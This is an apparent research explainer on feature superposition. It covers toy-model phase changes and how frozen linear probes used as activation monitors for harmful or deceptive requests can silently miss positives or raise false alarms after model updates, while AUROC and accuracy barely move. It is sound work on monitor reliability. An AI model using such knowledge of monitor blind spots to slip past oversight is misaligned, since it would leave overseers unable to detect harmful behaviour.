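# Whether features moving into superposition silently degrade fixed linear readouts

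## Features, shared directions and fixed readouts

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers at each layer. This list is the layer's activation, a vector in a space with one dimension per entry. Many properties of the input correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space. For example, if a text is in French, the activation extends further along one particular direction than it otherwise would. A linear readout estimates such a property by taking the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector, which takes very little compute. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, notes that developers increasingly run such readouts alongside deployed language models to flag harmful requests or deceptive intent, and leave the readouts unchanged when the model changes.

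A linear readout trained on one version of a model can become less accurate on later versions. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) show this in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Their prompts assigned tasks to several named entities, and they trained a linear classifier on a base model's activations to recover the task of the entity queried in the prompt. They applied the same classifier to later checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from reinforcement learning on code, and its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of new classifiers trained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so roughly half of the loss comes from a mismatch between the old classifier and the new activations. Ravulapalli and Chadha do not claim to know what kind of mismatch it is. One possibility is that the property initially had its own direction and later shared it with other properties.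 How much would such a change degrade a fixed readout, and would the failure be silent, meaning that the usual summary scores would barely change?

### Activations as sums of features

The usual model of these directions is additive. Call a property of the input whose value the network represents a feature, write $f_i$ for its value, and assume that $f_i$ is zero on most inputs (most texts do not mention a dog). Each feature adds its own vector $w_i$, the feature direction, to the activation, scaled by its value:

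$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the additive model as a hypothesis about trained networks rather than a settled fact. Some quantities, such as days of the week, seem to lie on circles instead of single lines. But the model covers a great deal and is simple enough to calculate with.

A space of $m$ dimensions holds at most $m$ mutually orthogonal directions. A dedicated feature is one whose direction is orthogonal to every other feature direction, so the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$ depends only on $f_i$. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, some directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The dot product with $w_i$ then also includes contributions from any overlapping features that are nonzero, and these contributions are called interference.

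Superposition is easy to confuse with a more harmless case, in which each neuron responds to several features but the feature directions are orthogonal. For example, if two features lie along two neurons and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but a linear readout can still separate them perfectly. Superposition depends on the overlap between feature directions, regardless of how those directions align with the neurons.

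In a language model nobody knows the true list of features, so nobody can simply inspect their overlaps. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got around this with a network so small that its feature directions are just the columns of a weight matrix. They built three assumptions about real data into the inputs: features are sparse, they outnumber the neurons, and some matter more than others. The input $x$ is the list of feature values itself (so $x_i$ is $f_i$). Each entry is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. One linear layer squeezes the list into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and a second layer, which reuses the same matrix transposed, tries to restore it:

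$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Here $b$ is a trained bias and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Training minimises a squared error in which each feature carries an importance weight $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Before the ReLU, output $i$ equals $\lVert w_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i$, where the middle sum is the interference. If only feature $j$ is present and $w_i \cdot w_j$ is negative, the ReLU clips the result to zero, which is the correct output. A small positive overlap does cause an error, though a slightly negative bias can cancel it while shrinking genuine signals a little. Without the ReLU, neither way of removing interference is available, and Elhage and colleagues show that the purely linear version of the network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

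With the ReLU it often does gain. Given five features and two dimensions, the network trained on dense inputs gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The arrangement depends on how sparse and how important the features are. Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that these shapes are partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

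### How much of a dimension a feature has

Elhage and colleagues measure sharing with a quantity they call feature dimensionality:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ rescaled to length 1. The numerator is the strength with which the network represents feature $i$. The denominator adds up how far every feature, $i$ included, extends along the same direction. For directions of length 1 the values follow from the angles. In a triangle, for instance, the other two directions each have a dot product of −1/2 with the first, so $D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3$.

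| Arrangement | Dimensions occupied | Dot products with the other directions | $D_i$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dedicated feature | 1 | all 0 | 1 |
| Opposite pair | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 2 | −0.5, −0.5 | 2/3 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 0.31, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 | 2/5 |

In each arrangement the dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions occupied (five times 2/5 is 2), and Shi and colleagues give the general bound that the sum over all features a layer represents cannot exceed the layer's width. $D_i$ is therefore useful for tracking how features share dimensions, but it is a poorer guide to a readout's errors because squaring removes the sign of each overlap. When present, a neighbour in the pentagon raises the score along $w_i$, which can cause a false positive in a classifier with a threshold, while the other member of an opposite pair lowers the score, which can cause a false negative.

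### Probes and dictionaries

A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted on labeled activations. It consists of a vector $v$ and a threshold $T$, and it flags an input when the score $v \cdot h$ reaches $T$, where $h$ is the input's activation vector. Probes usually also have an intercept, which only shifts the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) describe a typical guardrail probe in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They fitted a logistic regression to a language model's activations on harmful and benign prompts, then set $T$ so that at most 1% of a separate set of benign prompts reached it. A frozen probe applies $v$ and $T$ from one version of the network to a later version. A refit probe, fitted on the later version, serves as the comparison.

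The vector $v$ need not equal $w_i$. Fitting picks the vector that best separates the labelled examples, so it can tilt $v$ away from features that would otherwise be confused with feature $i$. If $w_i$ lies outside the span of all the other feature directions, some $v$ is orthogonal to all of them and still has a nonzero dot product with $w_i$. No such $v$ exists when the other directions span the whole space, because only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them. The tilt reflects the directions that existed and the features that were active in the data used for fitting, so it does not account for directions that move later.

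Unlike a probe, a dictionary does not require anyone to name a property in advance. It is a list of directions used to decompose activations, usually learned with a sparse autoencoder, a two-layer network trained on a large sample of unlabelled activations. In its basic form, the first layer computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + a)$ and the second computes a reconstruction $\hat{h} = Dz + c$. Training penalises both the distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ and the amount of activity in $z$. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, commonly many more than $m$, and each entry of $z$, called a latent, is the estimated amount of one direction in $h$. Shi and colleagues distinguish "latent" from "feature" because a good reconstruction does not prove that the learned directions are the network's own.

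A latent is nonzero exactly when the dot product of its row of $U$ with $h$ exceeds a cutoff set by its bias. The first layer of a frozen dictionary is therefore a large set of frozen linear probes, followed by a reconstruction step, and any result about a linear probe's score also applies to each latent before the ReLU.

### The score of an unchanged probe

Real activations contain things that no list of features accounts for, so add a residual $\xi$ to the sum. The score of a probe meant for feature $i$ then splits into three parts, as Shi and colleagues write it:

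$$v \cdot h = (v \cdot w_i)\,f_i \;+\; \sum_{j \neq i} (v \cdot w_j)\,f_j \;+\; v \cdot \xi$$

These are the signal, the interference and the residual noise. Further training can change every $w$ in this formula while $v$ stays fixed. If $w_i$ shortens or turns away from $v$, the signal weakens on every input that has the feature. If some other $w_j$ turns towards or away from $v$, the score changes only on inputs where $f_j$ is nonzero. The probe's score depends only on dot products with $v$, so two features can collapse onto each other without changing it, as long as both stay orthogonal to $v$.

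The interference term also affects inputs with and without feature $i$ differently. When feature $i$ is absent, one other active feature is enough to produce a false alarm. When feature $i$ is present, interference requires co-activation, where a second feature is nonzero on the same input. If features are independent and each is present on 1% of inputs, any given neighbour is active without feature $i$ on about one input in a hundred, and together with it on about one in ten thousand.

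A network's later layers train along with its feature directions, so they can adjust when those directions change, but a frozen probe cannot. Elhage and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a network's word embeddings are multiplied by an invertible matrix $M$ and the weights that follow by $M^{-1}$. The network computes exactly what it did before, but a probe attached from outside is not corrected by $M^{-1}$. In the toy model, any rotation of $W$ has this effect because it leaves $W^T W$ unchanged, and therefore every output and every feature's dimensionality. For example, if two dedicated features lie along the two axes of a plane and the plane rotates by a quarter turn, the frozen probe for the first feature can return the second with its sign reversed. Both features are still dedicated and the loss is the same, but the probe no longer reads the first feature. A frozen probe's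 failure on a language model is therefore not, by itself, evidence of superposition.

A score can also drift while every $w$ stays fixed, which the geometry does not account for. In the toy model, the feature values are the input, so training cannot change them. In a language model, earlier layers compute the feature values, so training can change $f_i$ itself, for example by making the network respond to a broader or narrower set of texts.

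### What the evaluation measures register

Studies of frozen readouts report different measures, and the same readout can score well on one and badly on another. Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the probe classifies correctly. It overstates how well a probe detects a sparse feature. If the feature is present on 1% of inputs, a probe that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of inputs with the feature that the probe flags at its threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of inputs without the feature that it flags. Shire and Kim call these two rates, measured at the threshold in use, the operating point.

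AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. It does not depend on a threshold, so, as Shire and Kim point out, it does not change when all scores shift by the same amount, even if the shift pushes many benign prompts over $T$. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed and 1% of them exceed $T$. Raising all scores by one standard deviation increases the false-positive rate to about 9% but leaves AUROC unchanged. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on verifying chains of reasoning, gives a more extreme example, in which every positive scores above every negative but much of both classes lies so close to the threshold that a tiny disturbance can flip the decisions. Unlike a uniform shift, interference from a sparse feature moves only some scores, so it can also change the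 ranking.

$R^2$ applies when the readout estimates a value instead of making a yes-or-no decision. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true values, so 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A frozen readout can fall below 0 because its scale has not been refitted to the new activations. The same formula, applied to whole activations, gives the share of variance that a dictionary's reconstruction explains.

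These numbers can differ widely, as a small example shows. Let two features share one dimension as an opposite pair, $h = f_1 - f_2$, each independently equal to 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear estimate of $f_1$ has an $R^2$ of exactly 1/2 however rare the features are, whereas applying a ReLU to $h$ first raises it to about 0.95 in this case. But the linear readout has an AUROC of 0.976 and, with a threshold at one half, an accuracy of 99.75%. The best linear estimate is $h/2 + 0.05$. It gives 0.55 on inputs with only the first feature, where the true value is 1, and −0.45 on inputs with only the second, where the true value is 0. Those two groups account for about four fifths of the squared error, but the threshold classifies every input in them correctly.

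Measures with similar names can differ in whether they reset the threshold after an update. Duan records recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which is computed by choosing a threshold that gives that rate on the scores before the update and another that gives it on the scores after. Shire and Kim keep the old threshold and count how many benign prompts now reach it. Shifting all the scores by the same amount therefore changes Shire and Kim's count but not Duan's recall.

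## How training rearranges features in toy models

How much of a dimension a feature gets depends partly on the other features. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, giving a feature a direction lowers the loss on inputs that contain it, but any overlap with other directions raises the loss on some inputs. Which effect is larger depends on how often each feature is nonzero, how important it is and which other features tend to be active with it. A change in any of these can make a feature gain, share or lose a dimension, even if its own frequency and importance stay the same.

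### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. Elhage and colleagues gave the first feature an importance of 1 and varied the importance $I$ of the second from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the activation density $p = 1 - S$, the probability that a feature is nonzero, from 1 to 0.01. They trained ten networks at each setting and compared the results with three candidate solutions. The weights $W = [1, 0]$ keep the first feature and drop the second, $[0, 1]$ does the reverse, and $[1, -1]$ stores both in opposite directions.

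The loss of each candidate is easy to work out. A dropped feature costs its variance times its importance, because the bias can still supply its average value. For the toy model's inputs, the variance is $p/3 - p^2/4$. The opposite pair makes no error when at most one feature is nonzero. When both are nonzero, the activation holds only their difference, and each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The mean square of that smaller value is 1/6, and co-activation has probability $p^2$, so

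$$L_{[1,0]} = I\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right), \qquad L_{[0,1]} = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}, \qquad L_{[1,-1]} = (1+I)\,\frac{p^2}{6}$$

| Density $p$ | Importance $I$ | Keep first | Keep second | Opposite pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.104 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.0308 | 0.0018 |

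As features get rarer, the loss from dropping one falls roughly in proportion to $p$, while the loss from storing two in opposite directions falls with $p^2$, so storing both eventually gives the lower loss at any importance. For $I \le 1$, this happens when $p < 4I/(2+5I)$. Two equally important features should share the dimension once each is nonzero on fewer than 57% of inputs, while a feature a tenth as important as its partner should share it only when that figure is below 16%. Above the threshold, the more important feature has the dimension to itself.

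All three candidates' losses vary smoothly with $p$ and $I$, but the candidate with the lowest loss changes where two of the curves cross. The two losses are equal at the crossing, but the second weight jumps from 0 to −1. The lowest achievable loss therefore has a kink there, which Elhage and colleagues describe as a first-order phase change. The networks they trained showed the same regions with sharp boundaries.

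This comparison covers only three sets of weights. In a comment published with the work of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the expected loss for every possible pair of weights, leaving out the bias. He found that in one of the transitions the best weights change gradually with sparsity, which explains a blurry patch in the diagram of trained networks. He also found a solution missing from the comparison. When the features are dense and both important, the best weights are nearly equal, about $1/\sqrt{2}$ each, so the network stores the sum of the features and cannot separate them. The switch between this solution and the opposite pair appears to be discontinuous.

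With three features in two dimensions, a feature can lose its dedicated dimension even if its own statistics don't change. Elhage and colleagues consider four candidate arrangements. Two drop a feature. The third pairs the extra feature with one of the original two, and the fourth gives the extra feature its own dimension and stores the original two as an opposite pair. So if the extra feature becomes important enough, the original two can go from having a dimension each to sharing one. In networks with 20 features and five dimensions, sharing began among the least important features and reached the most important ones only at high sparsity.

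Shi and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Scherlis and colleagues that gives a cleaner criterion for sharing in another version of the toy model, where features are independent with mean 0 and the objective is quadratic. Sharing depends on the ratio $\mathbb{E}[f_i^4]/\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]^2$, which is 3 for a normal distribution. If the ratio is above 3, the most important features get dedicated dimensions, the least important get none, and those in between share. If it is below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is nonzero with probability $p$, and uniform between −1 and 1 when nonzero, has a ratio of $9/(5p)$, which exceeds 3 when $p$ is below 0.6.

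### From a pentagon to two opposite pairs

The same kind of switch occurs between shared arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on five equally important features in two dimensions, each with a density of 0.05, and the best solution was a regular pentagon. They then changed the density of one feature. The other four directions moved away from it when it was more frequent and towards it when it was rarer. Once it was rare enough, two opposite pairs replaced the pentagon, and the rare feature's vector shrank to zero. The dimensionality of each common feature rose from 2/5 to 1/2, while the rare feature's fell from 2/5 to 0.

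*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact loss for the limit in which no input has more than one nonzero feature. The formula gives a rough estimate of how rare a fifth feature must be before dropping it and storing the other four in two opposite pairs gives a lower loss than storing all five in a pentagon. If the loss on an input whose only feature has been dropped is set to 1, the loss on an input with a feature stored in the pentagon is about 0.047, mostly because the network reproduces that feature's value imperfectly and partly because the two neighbouring outputs respond to it. The loss on an input with a feature stored in an opposite pair is zero. If the fifth feature occurs $r$ times as often as each of the others, the total loss is $0.047(4 + r)$ for the pentagon and $r$ for the two pairs. These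 are equal at $r \approx 0.2$, so the switch comes when the fifth feature is about five times rarer than each of the others. The real threshold for $r$ in this limit is somewhat lower, because a deformed pentagon can have a lower loss than a regular one.

Elhage and colleagues trained fresh networks at each density, so their experiment doesn't show a pentagon collapsing during training. Gradient descent often got stuck in two dimensions, so they fitted each case several times and took the solution with the lowest loss. The solutions that got stuck show the loss of each arrangement on both sides of the switch, and the two curves cross. The best solution therefore jumps as the data change, but a network that has already settled into a pentagon may stay there, at least for a while. McGrath's calculation suggests the same, because for some settings the loss has two separate minima, and the better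 one can be much harder to reach.

### Jumps within one training run

Networks also jump between arrangements while the data stay fixed. Elhage and colleagues followed a network with many equally important features, all of which ended up in opposite pairs. The dimensionality of some features stayed level for a time, then changed abruptly as features swapped places. The loss dropped at the same moments, but the first drop was very small and only the second was large. The researchers suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many such small jumps.

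Chen and colleagues explain where training slows between jumps by looking for critical points in networks with two hidden dimensions. Critical points are weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero, so gradient descent slows down near them. Regular polygons with four to eight corners, which they call k-gons, are critical points, and any leftover features have vectors of length zero. A network can therefore spend a long time in one polygon even when a better arrangement exists.

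To test this, they trained networks on 1,000 examples with six features, starting near a four-cornered arrangement of two opposite pairs so that the runs would pass through high-loss critical points. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then fell suddenly, and the plateaus matched the calculated losses of the critical points. In some runs, a feature the network had dropped gained a direction, and the two pairs opened into a pentagon. The loss fell by about a third, from 0.104 to 0.069, a drop easily visible on the loss curve.

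This is the reverse of the change in the five-feature experiment. Gradient descent tends to lower the loss, so a pentagon should turn into two opposite pairs during training only if the data change enough to make the pairs better. None of these toy experiments changed the data partway through a run, so they give only indirect evidence about that case, which is the closest to further training of a language model.

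Chen and colleagues also found a transition in the Bayesian posterior over the weights that they never saw during gradient descent. Between 600 and 700 training examples, the most probable arrangement changes from the pentagon to the hexagon. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.048), but they think a training run may just be very unlikely to move from one to the other. So a particular network will not necessarily adopt an arrangement because it has a lower loss.

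A feature can also lose its direction because of individual training examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the toy model, with 10,000 very sparse features and two hidden dimensions, on limited datasets. On small datasets, the activations of the training examples formed a polygon, and the feature directions looked scattered. On large datasets, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest.

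In comments published with that work, Adam Jermyn described repeating a single example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The repeated example took one corner of the pentagon and displaced a feature. With more than five repeated examples, all five features disappeared. He also saw networks trained on 10,000 examples without repeats briefly learn features, then lose them by the end of the run.

### Correlated features

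The calculations so far assume that features are independent. An opposite pair produces errors only when both features are active, so its loss depends heavily on how they are correlated. If two equally important features are always nonzero on the same inputs, with independent values, the opposite pair produces errors on a fraction $p$ of inputs instead of $p^2$. Its loss is then $p/3$, slightly worse than dropping one feature. Giving both features the same direction, with weights of $1/\sqrt{2}$, reduces the loss to $p/12$. At a density of 0.1, the loss is 0.033 for the opposite pair, 0.031 for dropping one feature and 0.008 for the shared direction. If the two features never occur together, the opposite pair has zero loss.

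Elhage and colleagues found that trained toy networks make correlated features orthogonal when there is room. When there isn't, the features lie close together, and under still more pressure they merge into a single direction that represents their sum. Mutually exclusive features tend to point in opposite directions. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, sparse data produced a hexagon in which the members of each pair were neighbours. As the data became denser, the members of each pair gradually merged.

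Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that when features are correlated, interference can carry information about the feature it is added to. They argue that the 2022 account is incomplete for realistic data because it treats interference as noise that the network must keep small or filter out. They trained the same kind of network to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia. Given the word "Beatles" alone, the network reconstructed almost nothing, but in 81% of the passages containing that word, the other words improved the reconstruction. The overlaps between related words are therefore helpful, and training does not push these words apart as it does independent features.

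In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used 12 features whose correlations form a circle, like those of the months of the year. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the feature directions also formed a circle. Between six and ten dimensions, they formed opposite pairs, and at twelve they were orthogonal. The correlations were the same throughout, so the arrangement also depends on the number of hidden dimensions.

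Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours arrangements that exploit correlations. Filtering out interference requires directions of roughly length 1, so the squared weights add up to about the number of features, whereas projecting the data onto its main $m$ directions of variation requires a total of only $m$. In the Wikipedia networks, clusters of related words faded as the width grew to 800 and came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. A later stage of training with different word statistics or a different weight decay could therefore shift many directions at once, though they did not test this within a single run.

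### Wide networks

Elhage and colleagues thought superposition would probably generalise to real networks, but were much less sure about the neat shapes and the jumps during training. Later results support that caution. Shi and colleagues note that the quadratic objective used by Scherlis and colleagues favours one large shared block where the ReLU model forms several small shapes.

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained a much larger version of the 2022 model, with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them nonzero on a typical input. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with lengths near zero, even though all the features had identical statistics. Wider networks represented more features, and at a critical width they represented all of them. Even the narrow networks used superposition,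 because they always represented more features than they had dimensions.

A simple comparison gives the critical width. The error from dropping a feature does not depend on the width $m$, whereas the error from interference grows with the mean number $\bar{E}$ of nonzero features and shrinks as $m$ grows. For $n$ features in total, the two balance at a width that scales as

$$m^* \sim \bar{E}\,\log\frac{n}{\bar{E}}$$

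The share of features represented rises gradually to 100%, which is the main difference from the abrupt switches reported in 2022. But below the critical width, each feature is either represented or not, so a probe for a particular feature could still degrade abruptly.

Guo and colleagues compared separately trained networks of different widths. Further training doesn't normally change a network's width, but it can change the data. With 10,000 features, going from 50 nonzero features per input to 100 raises the critical width by about three quarters. The best solution for a network just above the old critical width would then leave some features out. When features differ in frequency, the rare ones are the most likely to be left out, since Guo and colleagues found that networks represent frequent features first and give them more room.

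### What the loss curve leaves out

Someone watching only the loss would notice the large drops in Chen and colleagues' six-feature runs, but in a network with thousands of features, a similar step would change only a tiny share of the total loss. The pentagon and the two pairs have equal losses at the point where the best arrangement changes from one to the other, so a network that moved from the pentagon to the pairs near that point would end with almost the same loss, even though it had dropped one feature and changed the directions of the other four. Two features with the same statistics could also exchange directions without any lasting effect on the loss.

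Some movements leave the loss unchanged throughout. In Chen and colleagues' pentagon with six features, the dropped feature can have any sufficiently short vector, because negative biases cancel its effect on every output. Moving that vector can still change a frozen probe's score.

The loss can also fall while every direction stays in place. In the same network, the step after the pentagon formed changed only the dropped feature's bias, from a negative value to 1/12, the feature's average value. The loss fell by 10%, from 0.069 to 0.062.

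Changing the training data makes the loss curve even harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues warn that losses at different sparsities are not comparable, because the networks are solving different tasks. If a feature becomes rarer and the network drops it, the total loss may well fall, because the feature now contributes less error than before.

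## A new feature arrives on the probe's direction

In the toy model, a dedicated feature can end up sharing its dimension once features become rare enough, and the simplest way to share is an opposite pair. Suppose this happens to a feature that someone already monitors. Feature 1 starts out dedicated, with a direction $w_1$ of length 1, and its probe has $v = w_1$ and $T = 1/2$. Each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and there is no residual noise. At first the score equals $f_1$ and the probe makes no mistakes. The network then learns feature 2 and stores it along $w_2 = -w_1$, while $w_1$ stays where it was. The frozen probe's score becomes

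$$v \cdot h = f_1 - f_2$$

### The four input patterns

Two on/off features give four possible kinds of input. The shares below are for independent features that are each present on 1% of inputs.

| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Share of inputs | Score before | Score after | Decision after | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 98.01% | 0 | 0 | no flag | correct |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99% | 1 | 1 | flag | correct |
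| 0 | 1 | 0.99% | 0 | −1 | no flag | correct |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 1 | 0 | no flag | miss |

The probe is wrong only when the features are active together, and then it always misses feature 1. The figures below are calculations from this table, not experimental results.

Accuracy falls from 100% to 99.99%, because one input in 10,000 contains both features. Recall falls from 100% to 99%, because feature 2 appears in 1% of the inputs that contain feature 1. The false-positive rate stays at zero.

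AUROC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, counting ties as half. A positive scores 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, while a negative scores 0 with probability 0.99 and −1 otherwise. The positive therefore scores higher with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9901, and the two tie with probability 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The AUROC is 0.9901 + 0.0099/2 ≈ 0.995.

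$R^2$ falls much further than recall, which drops by one percentage point. As an estimate of $f_1$, the new score has an error of $-f_2$, whose mean square is 0.01. The variance of $f_1$ is 0.0099, so $R^2$ falls from 1 to $1 - 0.01/0.0099 \approx -0.01$. Always guessing the average of $f_1$ would now give a slightly smaller mean squared error than using the frozen score.

The two features need not be equally common. If feature 1 has frequency $p$ and feature 2 has frequency $q$, then

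$$\text{recall} = 1 - q, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - pq, \qquad \text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{q(1-q)}{2}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{q}{p(1-p)}$$

Recall depends only on how common feature 2 is. If feature 2 is present on 10% of inputs and feature 1 is still present on 1%, recall drops to 90% and AUROC to 0.955, but accuracy is still 99.9%. $R^2$ is about −9.

When feature values are graded, the probe catches some of the inputs on which both features are present. Suppose that each feature, when present, is uniform between 0 and 1, and that the probe should flag inputs on which $f_1$ is at least 1/2. When both features are present and $f_1$ is at least 1/2, the score still reaches the threshold if $f_2$ is at most $f_1 - 1/2$. This happens a quarter of the time, so the probe misses three quarters of these inputs.

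### Why a threshold hides negative interference

In the on/off example, 99% of the squared error comes from inputs that contain only feature 2. Their score moved from 0 to −1, but both values are below the threshold, so the decision did not change. A plot of the scores would show a new cluster at −1, but recall and accuracy are the same as if those scores had stayed at 0.

The toy model's ReLU filters out negative interference in the same way, and Elhage and colleagues point out that this is why training tends to produce negative rather than positive interference. So a thresholded probe looks nearly intact in the arrangements that give the network the lowest loss. Applying a ReLU to the frozen score, without refitting, brings $R^2$ back up from −0.01 to 0.99.

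Neither the threshold nor the ReLU helps when both features are active. On such an input, the toy network's own output for feature 1 is zero, and so is the probe's score. This miss is harmless in the toy model, where everything passes through one small layer, because the network cannot act on a feature that its later layers cannot read. That reasoning is much weaker for a language model, which could carry the same information at another layer or another position in the text.

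### The limit on refit linear readouts

Refitting the probe doesn't fix the misses. The activation along this dimension now takes only three values. Feature 1 is always present at 1, never present at −1, and present on about one in 10,000 inputs at 0. Any sensible threshold lies between 0 and 1 and gives the same decisions as before. A refit probe therefore has the same recall, accuracy and AUROC as the frozen one.

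Experiments such as Ravulapalli and Chadha's use the gap between an old classifier and a new one to measure how far the activations have moved away from the old classifier. In the opposite-pair example, that gap is zero even though sharing a dimension caused every error. Sharing can harm both probes equally, so its effects can show up in the loss that remains after refitting.

Measured by $R^2$, refitting does help, but only halfway. The first improvement comes from the intercept. The score is too low by 0.01 on average, and adding 0.01 raises $R^2$ from −0.01 to 0. The second comes from the slope. Halving the score makes the estimate too small when only feature 1 is present, but it also halves the error when only feature 2 is present, and this trade raises $R^2$ to 1/2. No linear readout can do better, because the best achievable $R^2$ is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and $h$:

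$$R^2_{\text{best}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_1)}{\mathrm{Var}(f_1) + \mathrm{Var}(f_2)}$$

This gives the limit of 1/2 that Shi and colleagues derived for equally frequent features. If feature 2 is ten times as common as feature 1 (10% against 1%), the limit falls to about 0.10. This is because a straight line has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot rise with feature 1 above zero and stay flat below zero, as a ReLU does.

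Shi and colleagues also give a bound for larger arrangements. If $n$ uncorrelated features with equal variance share $m$ dimensions, any set of linear readouts has a total squared error across the features of at least $n - m$ times that variance, so the average $R^2$ is at most $m/n$. This gives 1/2 for the opposite pair, 2/3 for the triangle and 2/5 for the pentagon, which equal the feature dimensionalities. In these regular arrangements, a feature's dimensionality is therefore also the best $R^2$ a refit linear readout can reach.

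The limit remains when features are correlated, as real features are. Prieto and colleagues tested it in a network that stored 10,000 words from Wikipedia in 800 dimensions, using 0.5 as the cutoff for successful recovery. A nonlinear decoder recovered 4,073 words that no linear decoder could. Linear recovery worked for the 522 most frequent words.

### From misses to false alarms

The new feature can point in any direction. Let $w_2$ have length 1 and a dot product of $c$ with $w_1$, so that the frozen probe's score is $f_1 + c f_2$. An input with only feature 2 then scores $c$, and an input with both features scores $1 + c$. The probe gives a false alarm on feature 2 alone if $c$ is at least 1/2, which means $w_2$ is within 60 degrees of $w_1$. It misses feature 1 when both are present if $c$ is below −1/2, which means $w_2$ is more than 120 degrees from $w_1$. Between those angles, a single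 new feature changes the scores but not the decisions, though several small overlaps can add up in a wide network.

The table keeps both features independent and at 1%.

| $c$ | Error | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | AUROC | $R^2$ of the frozen score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | misses when both are present | 99% | 0% | 99.99% | 0.995 | −0.01 |
| −0.8 | misses when both are present | 99% | 0% | 99.99% | 1 | 0.35 |
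| −0.3 | none | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | none | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | false alarms on feature 2 alone | 100% | 1% | 99.01% | 1 | 0.35 |
| 1 | false alarms on feature 2 alone | 100% | 1% | 99.01% | 0.995 | −0.01 |

AUROC and $R^2$ are the same for $c$ and $-c$, so neither distinguishes a probe that misses positives from one that raises false alarms. At $c = 0.8$, almost half of all flags are false, yet AUROC is exactly 1 because any threshold between 0.8 and 1 would separate the classes perfectly. The frozen probe still uses 1/2. At $c = -0.8$, a threshold of 0.1 would remove every miss.

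For every $c$ strictly between −1 and 1, a refit probe can tilt away from $w_2$ and recover feature 1 completely, as long as no other feature interferes in the second dimension. In an example with more features from Prieto and colleagues, a linear decoder recovered the months of the year with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although none of the twelve month directions was orthogonal to the others. Tilting the probe doesn't help when the two directions are exactly opposite. The gap in recall between the frozen and refit probes is therefore an odd measure of damage, since it is one point at $c = -0.8$, where refitting can fully repair the loss, and zero at $c = -1$, where refitting cannot fully repair it.

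*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) singles out positive overlap as the harmful kind, because a more positive dot product makes another feature more likely to corrupt the reconstruction. The error counts in the example support this, since false alarms are 99 times as common as misses. But the two error rates are equal, at 1% of negatives and 1% of positives, and misses may well do more harm when a monitor is looking for rare and dangerous requests.

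The toy arrangements of independent features would also lead one to expect misses. The pentagon's positive overlaps are 0.31, too small to cause a false alarm at this threshold, while its negative overlaps are −0.81, large enough to cause a miss. Correlated features are the main exception, since toy networks often place them close together. In Prieto and colleagues' network, for example, "December" adds to the reconstruction of "Christmas". When related words occur without the target word, a negative bias and a ReLU keep the network's own output near zero. A frozen probe with an old threshold lacks this correction, so it could start to flag texts that merely resemble its targets.

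### How many positive examples a test needs

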